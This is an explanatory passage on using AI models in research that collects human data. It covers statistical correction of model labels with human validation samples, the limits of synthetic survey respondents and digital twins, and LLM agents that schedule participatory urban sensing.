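A requester can use a validation sample to estimate the model's average error and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method that makes no assumptions about how the model works.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts and marks 30% as hateful. People then label a random 200 of them. The correction takes three steps:

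1. On the 200 checked posts, the model marks 28% as hateful and people mark 24%.
2. The model's figure is therefore about 4 points too high.
3. Subtracting 4 points from the 30% for all the posts gives a corrected estimate of 26%.

The model marked 28% of posts in the sample as hateful, compared with 30% in the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few hateful posts. The correction allows for this, unlike simply reporting the 24% that people found.

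It also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 200), or 3.0 points, for the human labels alone. Suppose the model and the people disagree on 12% of the checked posts. That is 24 posts, of which the model wrongly marks 16 as hateful and misses 8. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√((0.12 − 0.04²) ÷ 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 10,000)

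which is about 2.5 points. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, the uncertainty about the model's average error, so labelling another 100,000 posts by machine would hardly help.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 30% | 29% to 31% |
| 200 human labels | 24% | 18% to 30% |
| Both, with correction | 26% | 21% to 31% |

The uncorrected interval is by far the narrowest, but only because it ignores the model's mistakes.

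If the model and the people disagreed on more than about 18% of the checked posts, this simple correction would be less precise than the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula with a weight, λ, that controls how much the model's labels count:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (model share in all posts − model share in sample)

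A weight of 0 leaves the model out, and a weight of 1 gives the 26% above. Any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, and a suitable one makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. In this example, the best weight is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 25.3% with a standard error of 2.2 points.

The requester would need about 380 human-checked posts to get the same precision without a model. At the TikTok study's prices, checking them with three workers per post would cost about $58, compared with about $42 for the 200 checked posts and 10,000 machine labels. A requester who only wants to know the overall share therefore saves about 28%, far less than one would expect from the price of a machine label. The saving is larger if the human labels come from expensive experts or the model is more accurate.

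### Correcting a comparison

A single correction for the whole dataset would not have rescued the comparison between the two parties, where the overall share was almost right. The errors must be measured within each group. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, do this for regressions with a method called design-based supervised learning. It works as follows:

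1. The researcher draws a random sample of texts for experts to label, and records the probability that each text had of being chosen.
2. A statistical model learns to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other known facts, such as the author's party. The researcher splits the data into parts so that no text's own expert label influences its prediction.
3. Every text receives an adjusted value. For texts without an expert label, this is just the prediction. For the others it is

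   prediction + (expert label − prediction) ÷ probability of being chosen

4. The researcher runs the regression on the adjusted values.

If experts check 200 of 10,000 posts, each post has a 2% chance of being chosen, so each checked post stands for 50. A checked post with a prediction of 0.7 that the expert labels as not hateful gets an adjusted value of 0.7 + (0 − 0.7) ÷ 0.02 = −34.3. This value makes no sense as a label for that post, but on average such corrections cancel the errors in the posts that nobody checked. If the researcher only wants an overall share and uses the language model's labels directly as predictions, averaging the adjusted values gives the same 26% as before.

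The method requires every text to have a known probability, above zero, of being chosen for checking. Researchers may check rare or difficult texts more often, as long as they know how much more often. They can't check only the texts on which models disagreed, because the texts on which models agreed would then have no chance of being chosen.

Egami and colleagues showed the need for a correction with a simulation in which the labels were 90% accurate, but the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then tested the method on 18 real datasets. In one, they estimated the share of misinformation in 500 texts, using 100 expert labels and a model that was right 78% of the time. Uncorrected intervals contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials, and corrected ones in 96%. The typical error was 4.3 percentage points with the correction and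 5.0 with the expert labels alone. On a toxicity dataset where the model was right only 57% of the time, the correction worked equally well, but the model's labels added almost nothing to the precision.

### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

If the researcher in the two-party example had people check 200 comments from each group, the corrected difference would on average be the true 6 points, but its 95% interval would run from about −1 to 13 points. Because that interval includes zero, the researcher would often be unable to draw a clear conclusion after the correction, even though the uncorrected labels had led to a confident but wrong one.

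Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off on a large scale. When they used human labels only to replace the model's labels on the checked texts, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed still gave a false positive. Design-based supervised learning reduced this rate considerably, and a related method lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, the corrected analyses missed real differences or got their sign wrong much more often, by up to 60 percentage points.

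The best overall strategy in the study was to collect 1,000 human labels and not use the model, which cut the overall error rate to about 20%. Model labels helped mainly when there were very few human ones. This seriously challenges the case for using machine labels in this kind of research, although the result may partly reflect the quality of older models.

The newer results are only slightly more favourable. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera applied design-based supervised learning to the tweets from Congress, and the correction moved every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human result. But with human labels for 10% of the tweets, the corrected intervals were wider than those from the human labels alone, by 20% with the best single model and 84% with the worst. Combining three models with downloadable weights gave intervals about as wide as those from the human labels alone, so the researcher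 would have gained nothing from the machine labels. The weight λ in prediction-powered inference is meant to prevent a poor model from making an estimate less precise, but it cannot make that model informative.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had more success with RoBERTa, a small, older model that they trained on nearly the whole hand-labelled dataset. Its uncorrected estimate for the tweets was close to the human one, but the comparison favours RoBERTa because the other models were given a few examples at most. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend it for researchers who can afford a large set of human labels but have far more texts than people could read.

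A requester can choose between these methods based on which mistake would be worse. Someone about to announce a new finding should correct the labels or rely on human ones, since a false positive could mislead other researchers. Someone screening many ideas for later study might accept more false positives to miss fewer real effects.

### When the human labels are in doubt

These corrections pull the estimate towards the human labels, so any mistakes in those labels end up in the result. Egami and colleagues list this as a limitation. Nakamura and colleagues raise the more basic objection that such methods assume every text has one true label.

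Suppose 12 of the 200 checked posts are ambiguous and the human checkers called all 12 harmless. If they had called them hateful instead, the share they labelled hateful would have been 30% rather than 24%, and the corrected estimate 32% rather than 26%. Both estimates are defensible, but 32% lies outside the confidence interval of 21% to 31% because the interval accounts only for sampling error. The researcher could report the range of estimates that the defensible labels allow, as Nakamura and colleagues propose, but the result would be even less precise.

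Ambiguity may also affect the result for the tweets from Congress, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a sharp attack on an opponent's policy is uncivil. The reversal would clearly be a labelling error only if several people labelled the same tweets independently and agreed with each other but not with the models.

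## Model answers in place of survey respondents

Survey respondents report on themselves, so a model that answers in their place is only predicting what they would say. For example, a model can estimate how many of a hospital's nurses would say they plan to leave within a year, but only the nurses know their plans.

FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages election polls, rejects simulated polls for this reason. According to the site's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), a poll measures opinion by interviewing people who represent a population, while a simulation infers what those people would probably say from demographic profiles, earlier surveys and other text. A prediction can still be useful, as a sales forecast is to a shop that can't interview every customer. Whether it can replace a survey depends on its accuracy and on what the requester wants to learn.

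### The case for asking a model

Fewer people now respond to surveys, which makes polling far more expensive, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026). A synthetic respondent, a model that answers a survey as a described person or group would, costs very little and replies almost at once. Hullman, Broska and colleagues review other arguments for using synthetic respondents in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). Models might stand in for elites, small minorities and other hard-to-reach groups, answer questionnaires that would exhaust a person, and simulate people from the past.

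The low price covers only the model's answers, and a requester who wants to check them must pay for human answers too. Generating more synthetic respondents is no substitute for this check because, as FiftyPlusOne points out, they are all draws from one model and add no information about the public. With 50,000 randomly chosen people, the margin of error on a percentage is about 0.4 points. The same formula gives 0.4 points for 50,000 synthetic respondents, but their estimate could still be ten points off.

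Quick answers are most valuable when something new has happened, but that is also when a model has the least relevant information. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), synthetic samples came within about 4 points of the real result on a question that pollsters often ask, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. These figures come from a summary in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026). The original study appeared in a series published by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people.

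For groups that are hard to reach, the requester has few real answers to compare with the model's, and the model's errors may also be larger. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a test by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in which synthetic answers were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Models do not tire, but their answers still depend on how many questions they receive at once. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found that five models gave noticeably different answers when they received 68 questions in 12 parts instead of all at once.

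### From demographic profiles to digital twins

Argyle and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters, and had it answer as each of them. Its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 or more overall, but at only about 0.02 for political independents in 2020, as Tigre and Souto note. A likely reason is that party affiliation strongly predicts how people vote, and independents have none.

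Prompts today look much the same. The requester lists a person's age, sex, education, region and perhaps politics, then asks the model to choose one answer or give a probability for each.

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from extensive data about one real person. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from long interviews. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers compared each twin's accuracy with how consistently the person answered the same questions a second time. Twins built from interviews and surveys reached 86% of that consistency, compared with 74% for twins built only from demographics.

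Twin-2K-500, a public dataset by Toubia and colleagues (2025), covers 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions in four rounds. Its standard digital twins, which run on GPT-4.1-mini, predicted 71.7% of the answers the researchers had withheld. That is about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which implies that people did so about 82% of the time.

These percentages mean little without a simple baseline to compare them with. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, using data from 63 countries for the latter. It compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the US questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model only matched it. On the values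 questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while models that gave a single answer were right 17% to 25% of the time.

The table had an advantage because it drew on thousands of real answers to the same questions, which a requester with a new question would not have. Still, the result suggests that a model playing an individual adds little to what a demographic profile already implies.

### Averages

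A synthetic sample can have the right average but get the spread, the differences between groups or the relations between answers wrong. The average is usually the easiest to get right. Using 40 grocery products in the Twin-2K-500 data, Tigre and Souto calculated that people said they would buy a product at the given price 44.1% of the time and their digital twins 43.1%.

Model answers can depend heavily on the form of the prompt. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between human and model answers on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. On the US questions, the distance was 0.06 to 0.09 when models chose one answer and 0.01 to 0.02 when they gave probabilities. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the single answers from the two Claude models, while rerunning the same prompt changed 1% to 3%.

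Pew's test was less encouraging, and Smith concluded that digital twins do a poor job of estimating the public mood. Elections offer another check because the true result becomes known. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares both methods in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 points for same-day polling averages. Fourteen races is a small sample, and Verasight has an interest in the result. An average of many polls is also harder to beat than a single poll, but a campaign can usually look up the average for free.

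Models share errors in polling too. FiftyPlusOne cites a February 2026 study in which every model overestimated how favourably voters viewed Kamala Harris in 2024.

### Spread

Real people's survey answers vary more than those of models standing in for them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a survey of 263 employees of Lithuanian businesses about their performance, work engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 models 11 facts about each of 100 of these employees, such as age, role and sector, and had the models answer as those employees. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across the questions was 1.19 points for people and 0.79 for models. The models chose the ends of the scale less often than people did and the middle more often. A simple classifier could tell synthetic employees from real ones almost perfectly.

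Model answers that vary less than human answers can lead researchers to plan studies that are too small. On the engagement questions, the median model's answers had about half the human spread. Suppose a training course raises engagement by half a human standard deviation. An experiment would need about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If a model predicts the right rise but only half the spread, the effect looks like a full standard deviation, and the calculation gives only about 17 people per group. An experiment of that size would detect the real effect less than a third of the time.

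Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each sample from 0 to 1 on its overall similarity to the human data. The sample made by averaging the answers of all 37 models scored 0.56, lower than any single model's. A vote among models can remove random mistakes from labels, but in a survey the differences between respondents are part of the finding.

Model answers do not always vary much less than human answers. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models answer questions about AI as if they were participants in a 2024 survey across the European Union. Some models' answers varied nearly as much as the human answers on some topics. But a wide spread sometimes came with a large error in the average, so spread alone does not show that the data are good.

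### Differences between groups

Models often make groups look more different than they are. Chen and colleagues measured this with eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

eta-squared = variation between groups ÷ total variation

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models. More capable models were no better.

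Part of the excess comes from the narrow spread. If two equally large groups differ by half a standard deviation, group membership explains 6% of the variation. Halving the spread within each group raises that to 20%, even though neither average has changed. Chance also contributes, because the model figures are based on only about 100 profiles per question. With seven political groups, chance alone would make politics appear to explain about 6% of the variation. Neither effect comes close to producing 67%.

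A marketing team that relied on such data could easily choose the wrong customers. Chen and colleagues compared which group held the strongest view on each question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers pointed to a different group than the human data did in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The model also produced large divides where people barely differ. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, the gap between education groups was less than 5 points among real respondents and 74 points in the model's answers. The error rates are probably somewhat too high, again because the groups are small, but the 74-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

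Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also found that synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

The Lithuanian study found little exaggeration. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched an employee's role between non-managerial and managerial, the models' answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the employee's gender moved them by only 0.06, and the human data showed no gender difference. Exaggeration may therefore be worse for political and moral questions, where stereotypes are stronger, than for questions about work.

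Correcting the overall average does not reduce the error for every group. In a study by Krsteski and colleagues, cited by Tigre and Souto, such a correction reduced the error for non-Hispanic White respondents by 45% but increased it for women by 59%.

Tigre and Souto also warn against applying a panel to a narrower market. They measured how much human answers rise when the twins' predictions rise by one unit, where 1 is ideal. For grocery purchases, the figure was 0.80 to 0.93 across the full panel, but 0.21 to 0.28 when they used the panel to study high-income customers. This drop is hard to interpret because the full-panel figure was at least 0.87 at every income level. It may come from the mismatch between the panel and the target market rather than from worse twins of richer people.

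### Relations between answers

Researchers often want to know how answers to different questions are related, for example whether engaged employees also perform better. In the Lithuanian survey, employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and engaged employees rated their own performance higher. This link from attitudes through engagement to performance had a strength of 0.16. All but one of the 37 models reproduced its direction, but the median strength across the models was 0.42.

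Models also produced chains that the human data did not support. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose seven chains for which the human survey gave no clear evidence, and the median model showed a significant effect for two of them. With 263 people, the human survey could have missed a weak effect, so some of these chains may be real.

As a more practical test, the researchers used each model's answers to build a formula for predicting performance, then applied it to real employees. A formula built from human data explained 28% of the variation in performance. On average, the models' formulas did worse than predicting the same score for everybody, although four of the 37 performed as well as the one from human data.

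On the overall similarity score, the best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the real answers of the same 100 employees. A purely statistical simulation, which copied the distributions and correlations in the answers of 163 other employees, scored 0.82. This simulation is useful only to a requester who already has human data, and such a requester may not need a language model.

Experiments show a similar pattern. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Cui and colleagues, who had models repeat 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. If both figures held for one model, a significant result from it would be no evidence that people show the effect.

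D'Ecclesiis and colleagues call their results "cautiously constructive". Several models reproduced much of the real ranking of age and education groups on general attitudes to AI, and some also reproduced differences between countries. The models did worse on specific uses of AI at work. A ranking of groups can be useful even if the percentages are wrong, but the requester needs human data to know which rankings to believe.

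### How many interviews a twin can save

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examine whether digital twins let a researcher interview fewer people and still draw a valid conclusion, a property they call statistical substitutability. It depends on the question and study design, so the same twins may have it for one question but not another.

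Suppose a full study would interview N₀ people, but the researcher interviews only n of them and uses twins to make up the difference. Prediction-powered inference corrects the twins' average error, so a wrong average does no harm. The twins save interviews only if they help to predict who will answer above or below the average. If r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins', and V is the variance of the human answers, then the variance of each estimate is

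full human study: V ÷ N₀

fewer people plus unlimited twins: V × (1 − r²) ÷ n

The smaller study is at least as precise when

r² ≥ 1 − n ÷ N₀

To replace a quarter of the sample, n ÷ N₀ is 0.75, so r² must be at least 0.25 and r at least 0.5.

| Share of interviews replaced | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.71 |

At exactly these values, the researcher would need infinitely many twins, so in practice the correlation must be higher. With 750 interviews in place of 1,000, a correlation of 0.51 requires about 18,600 additional twins, and a correlation of 0.60 requires about 1,700. Each additional twin requires a real person who has already supplied a detailed profile. Even with a correlation of 0.60, the study therefore involves about 2,450 people, more than there are in Twin-2K-500.

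#### Right average, no saving

In an experiment, the condition can shift the answers of people and their twins in the same direction, which creates a correlation even if the twins don't help predict any individual's answer. Suppose people rate a policy 3 on average under one wording and 6 under another, with individual ratings varying widely under both. Twins that always answer 3 under the first wording and 6 under the second reproduce the effect. But the researcher can already estimate both averages from the people interviewed, and the twins' answers don't show who is above or below them. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the correlation within each condition.

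They applied this to 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500. The table shows six of them, with effects in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Human effect | Twin effect | Correlation within conditions | Most interviews twins could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (wording of a choice) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Anchoring (an irrelevant number) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Sunk cost (money already spent) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 | 0.0% |
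| Willingness to pay or accept | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 | 0.5% |
| Myside bias (favouring one's own side) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Proportion dominance (shares over totals) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |

In the framing experiment, the twins met the usual standard for success by showing a strong effect in the right direction, but they could not have saved a single interview. In the proportion dominance experiment, they got the direction of the effect wrong, but their answers gave the most information about individuals. The median correlation over the 12 experiments was 0.028. At that correlation, using the twins would save less than one interview in a study of 1,000 people.

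Wang and colleagues also simulated studies that had reached only 90% of their intended sample. In 500 attempts for each experiment, the twins never made up the missing 10%. In a smaller design with 114 people instead of 128, they succeeded in 18% of attempts for proportion dominance, 3% for myside bias and at most 1% for the rest. Many of those successes were probably luck, because the design requires a correlation of about 0.33. The correlation was 0.26 in the full data, but a small sample sometimes overstates it.

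#### A more favourable test

Classic bias experiments may be an unfair test of twins, since a personal profile reveals little about who will be swayed by an irrelevant number. Wang and colleagues therefore used a survey of 1,056 Democrats and Republicans, who had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side overestimated the other's hostility by 24 to 38 points, depending on the measure. Party membership is clearly relevant to these answers, and the six models included newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8.

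The correlations were higher but still too low to save many interviews. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.222, which would save at most about 5% of them. Qwen3.8 came closest to the human averages but still missed by about 16 points, roughly half the average gap it was meant to reproduce. Longer personal profiles helped some models and harmed others.

Human answers could correct most of the average error. With 500 of them, Llama 3.1 8B's error fell from 75 points to 7. The model's own answers had almost no correlation with people's, so the accuracy after correction came almost entirely from the human answers.

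The correlation may be weak partly because some people would answer differently next week, which makes them hard for any twin to predict. Wang and colleagues also tested only a few ways of building twins. Tigre and Souto report higher correlations for the same Twin-2K-500 twins, of 0.86 for grocery prices and about 0.39 for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together as more likely than one of them alone. A correlation of 0.86 would be enough to replace more than half of the interviews. But it may be that high partly because people and twins both accept low prices and reject high ones. A requester would need to know how well twins distinguish between people who see the same product at the same price.

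### Filling in for people who decline

As response rates fall, requesters could use models more narrowly, interviewing everyone who agrees and using the twins to help estimate what the others would have said. Tigre and Souto tested this by hiding some of the real answers in Twin-2K-500. They gave more weight to respondents who resembled the people with missing answers, used the twins' predictions as additional information, and repeated the test 1,000 times for each pattern of missing answers.

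When the chance of a missing answer depended only on known characteristics such as age, the estimated purchase rate was off by at most 0.04 points on average, and at least 95% of the confidence intervals contained the true rate. When the chance depended on the answer itself, the estimate was off by 1.8 points and only 4% of the intervals contained the true rate. Such a dependence could arise if people who like a product are more willing to answer questions about it. The requester cannot tell which case applies from the collected answers alone, because that would require knowing the missing ones.

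Tigre and Souto propose a rule with three outcomes:

- **Trust** the synthetic answers if a separate set of human answers, for the same question and population, reveals no serious error.
- **Correct** them if the requester also has a record of everyone invited and good reason to think that the missing answers depend only on known characteristics.
- **Walk away** otherwise.

The human answers must also come from people, which is no longer certain now that AI agents can complete online surveys.

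### Who sells synthetic samples and who refuses them

In March 2026, the news site Axios reported that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. The figure came from Aaru, a company that simulates respondents with AI agents, working for its client Heartland Forward. A note at the bottom of the release explained the method, but Axios' article looked like any other poll report, according to FiftyPlusOne. AAPOR, the US polling association, has disclosure rules meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

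Aaru has sold political research of this kind since at least 2024. In February, Simile, which builds AI systems to predict human behaviour, raised $100 million. In March, Qualtrics, a large survey software company, announced that clients could combine synthetic and human panels on its platform. Political campaigns are another potential market. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes the appeal of simulated focus groups, which are meant to show how hundreds or thousands of different voters would react without anyone speaking to them.

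Some of the best-known organizations that use polls have refused to replace respondents with AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) says that "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys" and that it does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, cited ethical and scientific concerns in a Pew interview.

FiftyPlusOne excludes synthetic polls from its averages and forecasts, including those that mix real and simulated respondents. It cites its definition of a poll and a statistical concern. Averaging polls works because each poll interviews different people and pollsters make partly different mistakes. Simulations may share the same training text and even the same earlier polls, so their errors are likely to overlap. If models learn from polls and polls then include model answers, the average could gradually stop reflecting what people think.

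Both sides have commercial interests. Aaru and Simile profit if clients trust simulations, and Verasight profits if they don't. Pew also built its reputation on interviewing people. Academic researchers have less at stake, and most of their studies support the refusals, at least for estimates published as public opinion.

### Uses that stand up

Synthetic respondents are most useful when a wrong answer does little harm and the final evidence will come from people. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In "validate-then-simulate", the researcher checks a model on some questions and then accepts its answers to related ones. This is risky because the same digital twins can do well on grocery prices and badly on a reasoning task. In "simulate-then-validate", the researcher uses the model to choose what to test on people and then runs the test.

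For example, a researcher with 20 versions of a message about vaccination could try all of them on a model, then test the three most promising on people. The researcher may miss the best version if the model ranks it too low. But the model cannot create a false finding, because the published result is based only on human answers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also consider models good enough for a pilot study that needs only the direction of an effect. This is reasonable when there are other reasons to expect the effect, but model answers also show effects that human answers do not, so a synthetic pilot is weak evidence that an effect exists. For deciding how many people to recruit, they recommend a statistical simulation based on earlier human data because it better preserves the spread of the answers.

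Pretesting a questionnaire is probably the safest use of models. Suppose a draft asks, "How satisfied are you with your pay and your manager?" A model may point out that somebody could like one and not the other. The researcher can see that this is true and split the question, without having to trust the model's answers about satisfaction. Models can also complete an online form hundreds of times to find missing options or a page that leads nowhere. A draft that a model can complete without errors may still confuse people, so it is worth testing the questionnaire with a few people before the survey begins.

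## Sensing tasks and the need to be there

In participatory sensing, commuters, couriers and drivers often take the readings by carrying a phone or instrument on trips they would make anyway. Suppose a city pays taxi drivers to carry particle sensors to measure how dirty the air is near its schools. The work has six steps, and a language model can help much more with some than with others.

| Step | In this example | What a language model can do |
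|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Particles near schools at drop-off time | Suggest options |
| Assigning people | Which drivers pass which schools, and when | Improve a plan made by other software |
| Travelling | Driving past the school | Nothing |
| Measuring | Taking the reading | Estimate it from other data |
| Reporting | Sending the reading with its time and place | Turn a message into a standard record |
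| Interpreting | Deciding whether a street needs attention | Summarise readings or judge photographs |

A model can read maps and residents' complaints and propose which streets to cover. But the city and its residents still have to decide whether dirty air near schools matters more than noise near a hospital, based on whose problems the city wants to solve first.

### Assigning people to places

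Drivers left to themselves would take many readings in the busy centre and few at the edges. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSense*, use language models to revise a schedule that sends people where readings are needed. They score a schedule with a coverage measure that rewards both the number of readings and how evenly they are spread:

coverage = α × evenness + (1 − α) × log₂(number of readings)

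Guo and colleagues set the weight α to 0.5 in their experiments. Evenness is the entropy of the readings, which is 0 if they all come from one place and highest if every place has the same number. Guo and colleagues calculate it at several scales of area and time, while the table uses a simpler version with only four districts.

| Readings in the four districts | Evenness | log₂ of total | Coverage |
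|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.55 | 3 | 2.27 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Doubling the readings in one district adds 0.5 to the score, while spreading the original eight readings across all four districts adds 1. The measure does not include accuracy, so a broken sensor counts as much toward coverage as a working one.

AgentSense works as follows:

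1. A classical planner, which is a conventional optimisation program, drafts a schedule that fits the budget and the drivers' available time.
2. If something changes, such as a road closure, a language model turns the news into a structured instruction.
3. A solver agent makes small edits to the schedule, such as replacing a driver or moving part of a route, and checks that the result is still feasible.
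4. An evaluation agent uses ordinary software to calculate coverage and cost, compares maps of the old and new schedules, and suggests further edits.
5. A memory agent records which edits helped, so that the solver can reuse them.

The last three steps repeat, for up to ten rounds in the experiments. The planner is needed because there are far too many possible schedules for a language model to search by itself. When GPT-4.1 was used alone to improve the schedules, it succeeded on 70% of the small taxi problems and 30% of the large ones, compared with 100% and 95% for AgentSense. GPT-4.1 often failed because it went over budget.

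#### What the agents added

Guo and colleagues built their test problems from two sets of location records. One covers more than 10,000 Beijing taxis over a week in 2008, and the other covers drivers for the ride-hailing company Grab in cities such as Jakarta. A small taxi problem had 20 drivers, 64 areas and a two-hour period, and a large one had 60 drivers, 1,024 areas and a six-hour period.

Across both datasets, AgentSense raised a fairly basic planner's coverage score by 0.6% to 1.6%. This gain is more useful than it sounds because the score is logarithmic. On the small taxi problems, it was equivalent to about 10% more readings with the same spread. The table compares the gain from AgentSense with the gain from using a better planner.

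| Taxi problems | Basic planner | Basic planner with AgentSense | Best planner | Best planner with AgentSense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.565 | 4.632 | 4.780 | 4.788 |
| Large | 5.602 | 5.662 | 5.701 | 5.708 |

The best planner alone beat the basic planner with AgentSense. Adding AgentSense to the best planner yielded only about 1% more readings, and on the large problems it used more than 800,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. A city with good planning software would therefore gain little coverage from the agents.

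The agents may be more useful when plans change. If an area closed or a driver dropped out, AgentSense usually found a new schedule that scored within about 1% of the original. However, Guo and colleagues don't compare this with rerunning the planner under the new conditions. AgentSense also explains its changes in words. Ten experts in urban sensing rated its explanations above those of single models on nearly every criterion, though drivers might judge them differently.

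Bad weather reduced coverage by 28% to 44%, far more than any other disturbance. Drivers who move more slowly reach fewer places, and rescheduling cannot make up for that. The experiments also used simulated workers, who moved at a constant speed and took no actual readings, so the results concern only the quality of the plans. A real driver may refuse a detour or forget to switch on the sensor.

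#### Sharing the work fairly

A planner that looks only at coverage tends to choose the same well-placed drivers again and again. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Grounded Multi-Agent Planning for Personalized and Fair Participatory Urban Sensing*, published in March 2026, add a fairness score of

1 ÷ (1 + number of times already selected)

and combine it with the coverage that each driver would add. Suppose the two scores count equally, leaving aside a rescaling step. A driver with a coverage gain of 0.9 who has already worked nine times scores (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.50. Another with a gain of 0.6 who has worked once scores (0.6 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.55 and gets the job.

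In a test with 30 workers and 60 tasks, choosing workers by coverage alone gave a few of them much of the work. Always choosing those with the fewest past tasks spread the work most evenly but gave the lowest coverage. The combined score kept coverage close to the best and spread the work much more evenly than choosing by coverage alone.

The system also uses a language model to represent each driver. This model accepts or declines tasks, adjusts the route to the driver's preferences and negotiates when two routes overlap. On medium-sized taxi problems, negotiation reduced the average overlap from 3.5% to 1.3%. On small ones, route satisfaction was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the best conventional planner.

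But nobody asked any drivers whether they were satisfied. The satisfaction score compares the types of area along a route with preferences in a simulated profile and, for the taxi data, subtracts a penalty for crime. The fairness formula would work just as well with real drivers, but the satisfaction result has the same weakness as a survey of synthetic respondents. A real driver should be able to overrule the model that negotiates for them. The crime penalty could also steer drivers away from the areas where residents most need air measurements, although the coverage score works against this.

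### Measuring and estimating

Once the schedule is ready, a person or a sensor still has to take the readings. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) calls agents that work with city data "semi-embodied", meaning that they have no body but are connected through software to traffic signals, databases and existing sensors. An agent with access to a working air sensor can fetch its current reading, but if the street has no sensor, the agent can only estimate what one would have shown.

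The estimate can draw on earlier readings, nearby sensors, the weather and the time of day. It can be very good when conditions change gradually or affect a whole district. But if somebody sets fire to a bin and nothing in the agent's data reflects it, the agent has the same information as on a day without a fire, so even a better model could not detect it.

Suppose a school's average particle reading is 10 on 90 days without smoke and 40 on 10 days with smoke. The city counts any day with a reading above 25 as bad. A simple model replaces any missing reading with the average of the available ones.

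| Readings available | Average after filling gaps | Bad days recorded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 days | 13 | 10 |
| 80 days, with a typical random fifth missing | 13 | 8 |
| The 90 clear days only | 10 | 0 |

With random gaps, the average is right but two bad days disappear, because each estimate of 13 is too low for a smoky day. The last row could occur if volunteers stayed home whenever there was smoke, and the filled-in data would then show perfectly steady air at the school. Bad weather can cause similar gaps by slowing drivers down, so readings may be missing when conditions are unusual and past readings predict them poorly. A model with smoke reports or readings from nearby streets could do much better, but those also depend on someone or something observing the smoke.

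#### How an estimate becomes an observation

If the agent writes its estimate into the same column as the readings, with the same time and coordinates, an analyst cannot tell an estimated 13 from a measured 13. The analyst would count 100 observations in the second row of the table when there were 80, and would overstate the precision of the average. Another model might later use the estimate to fill a gap on the next street, which would make the two streets look more alike than they are.

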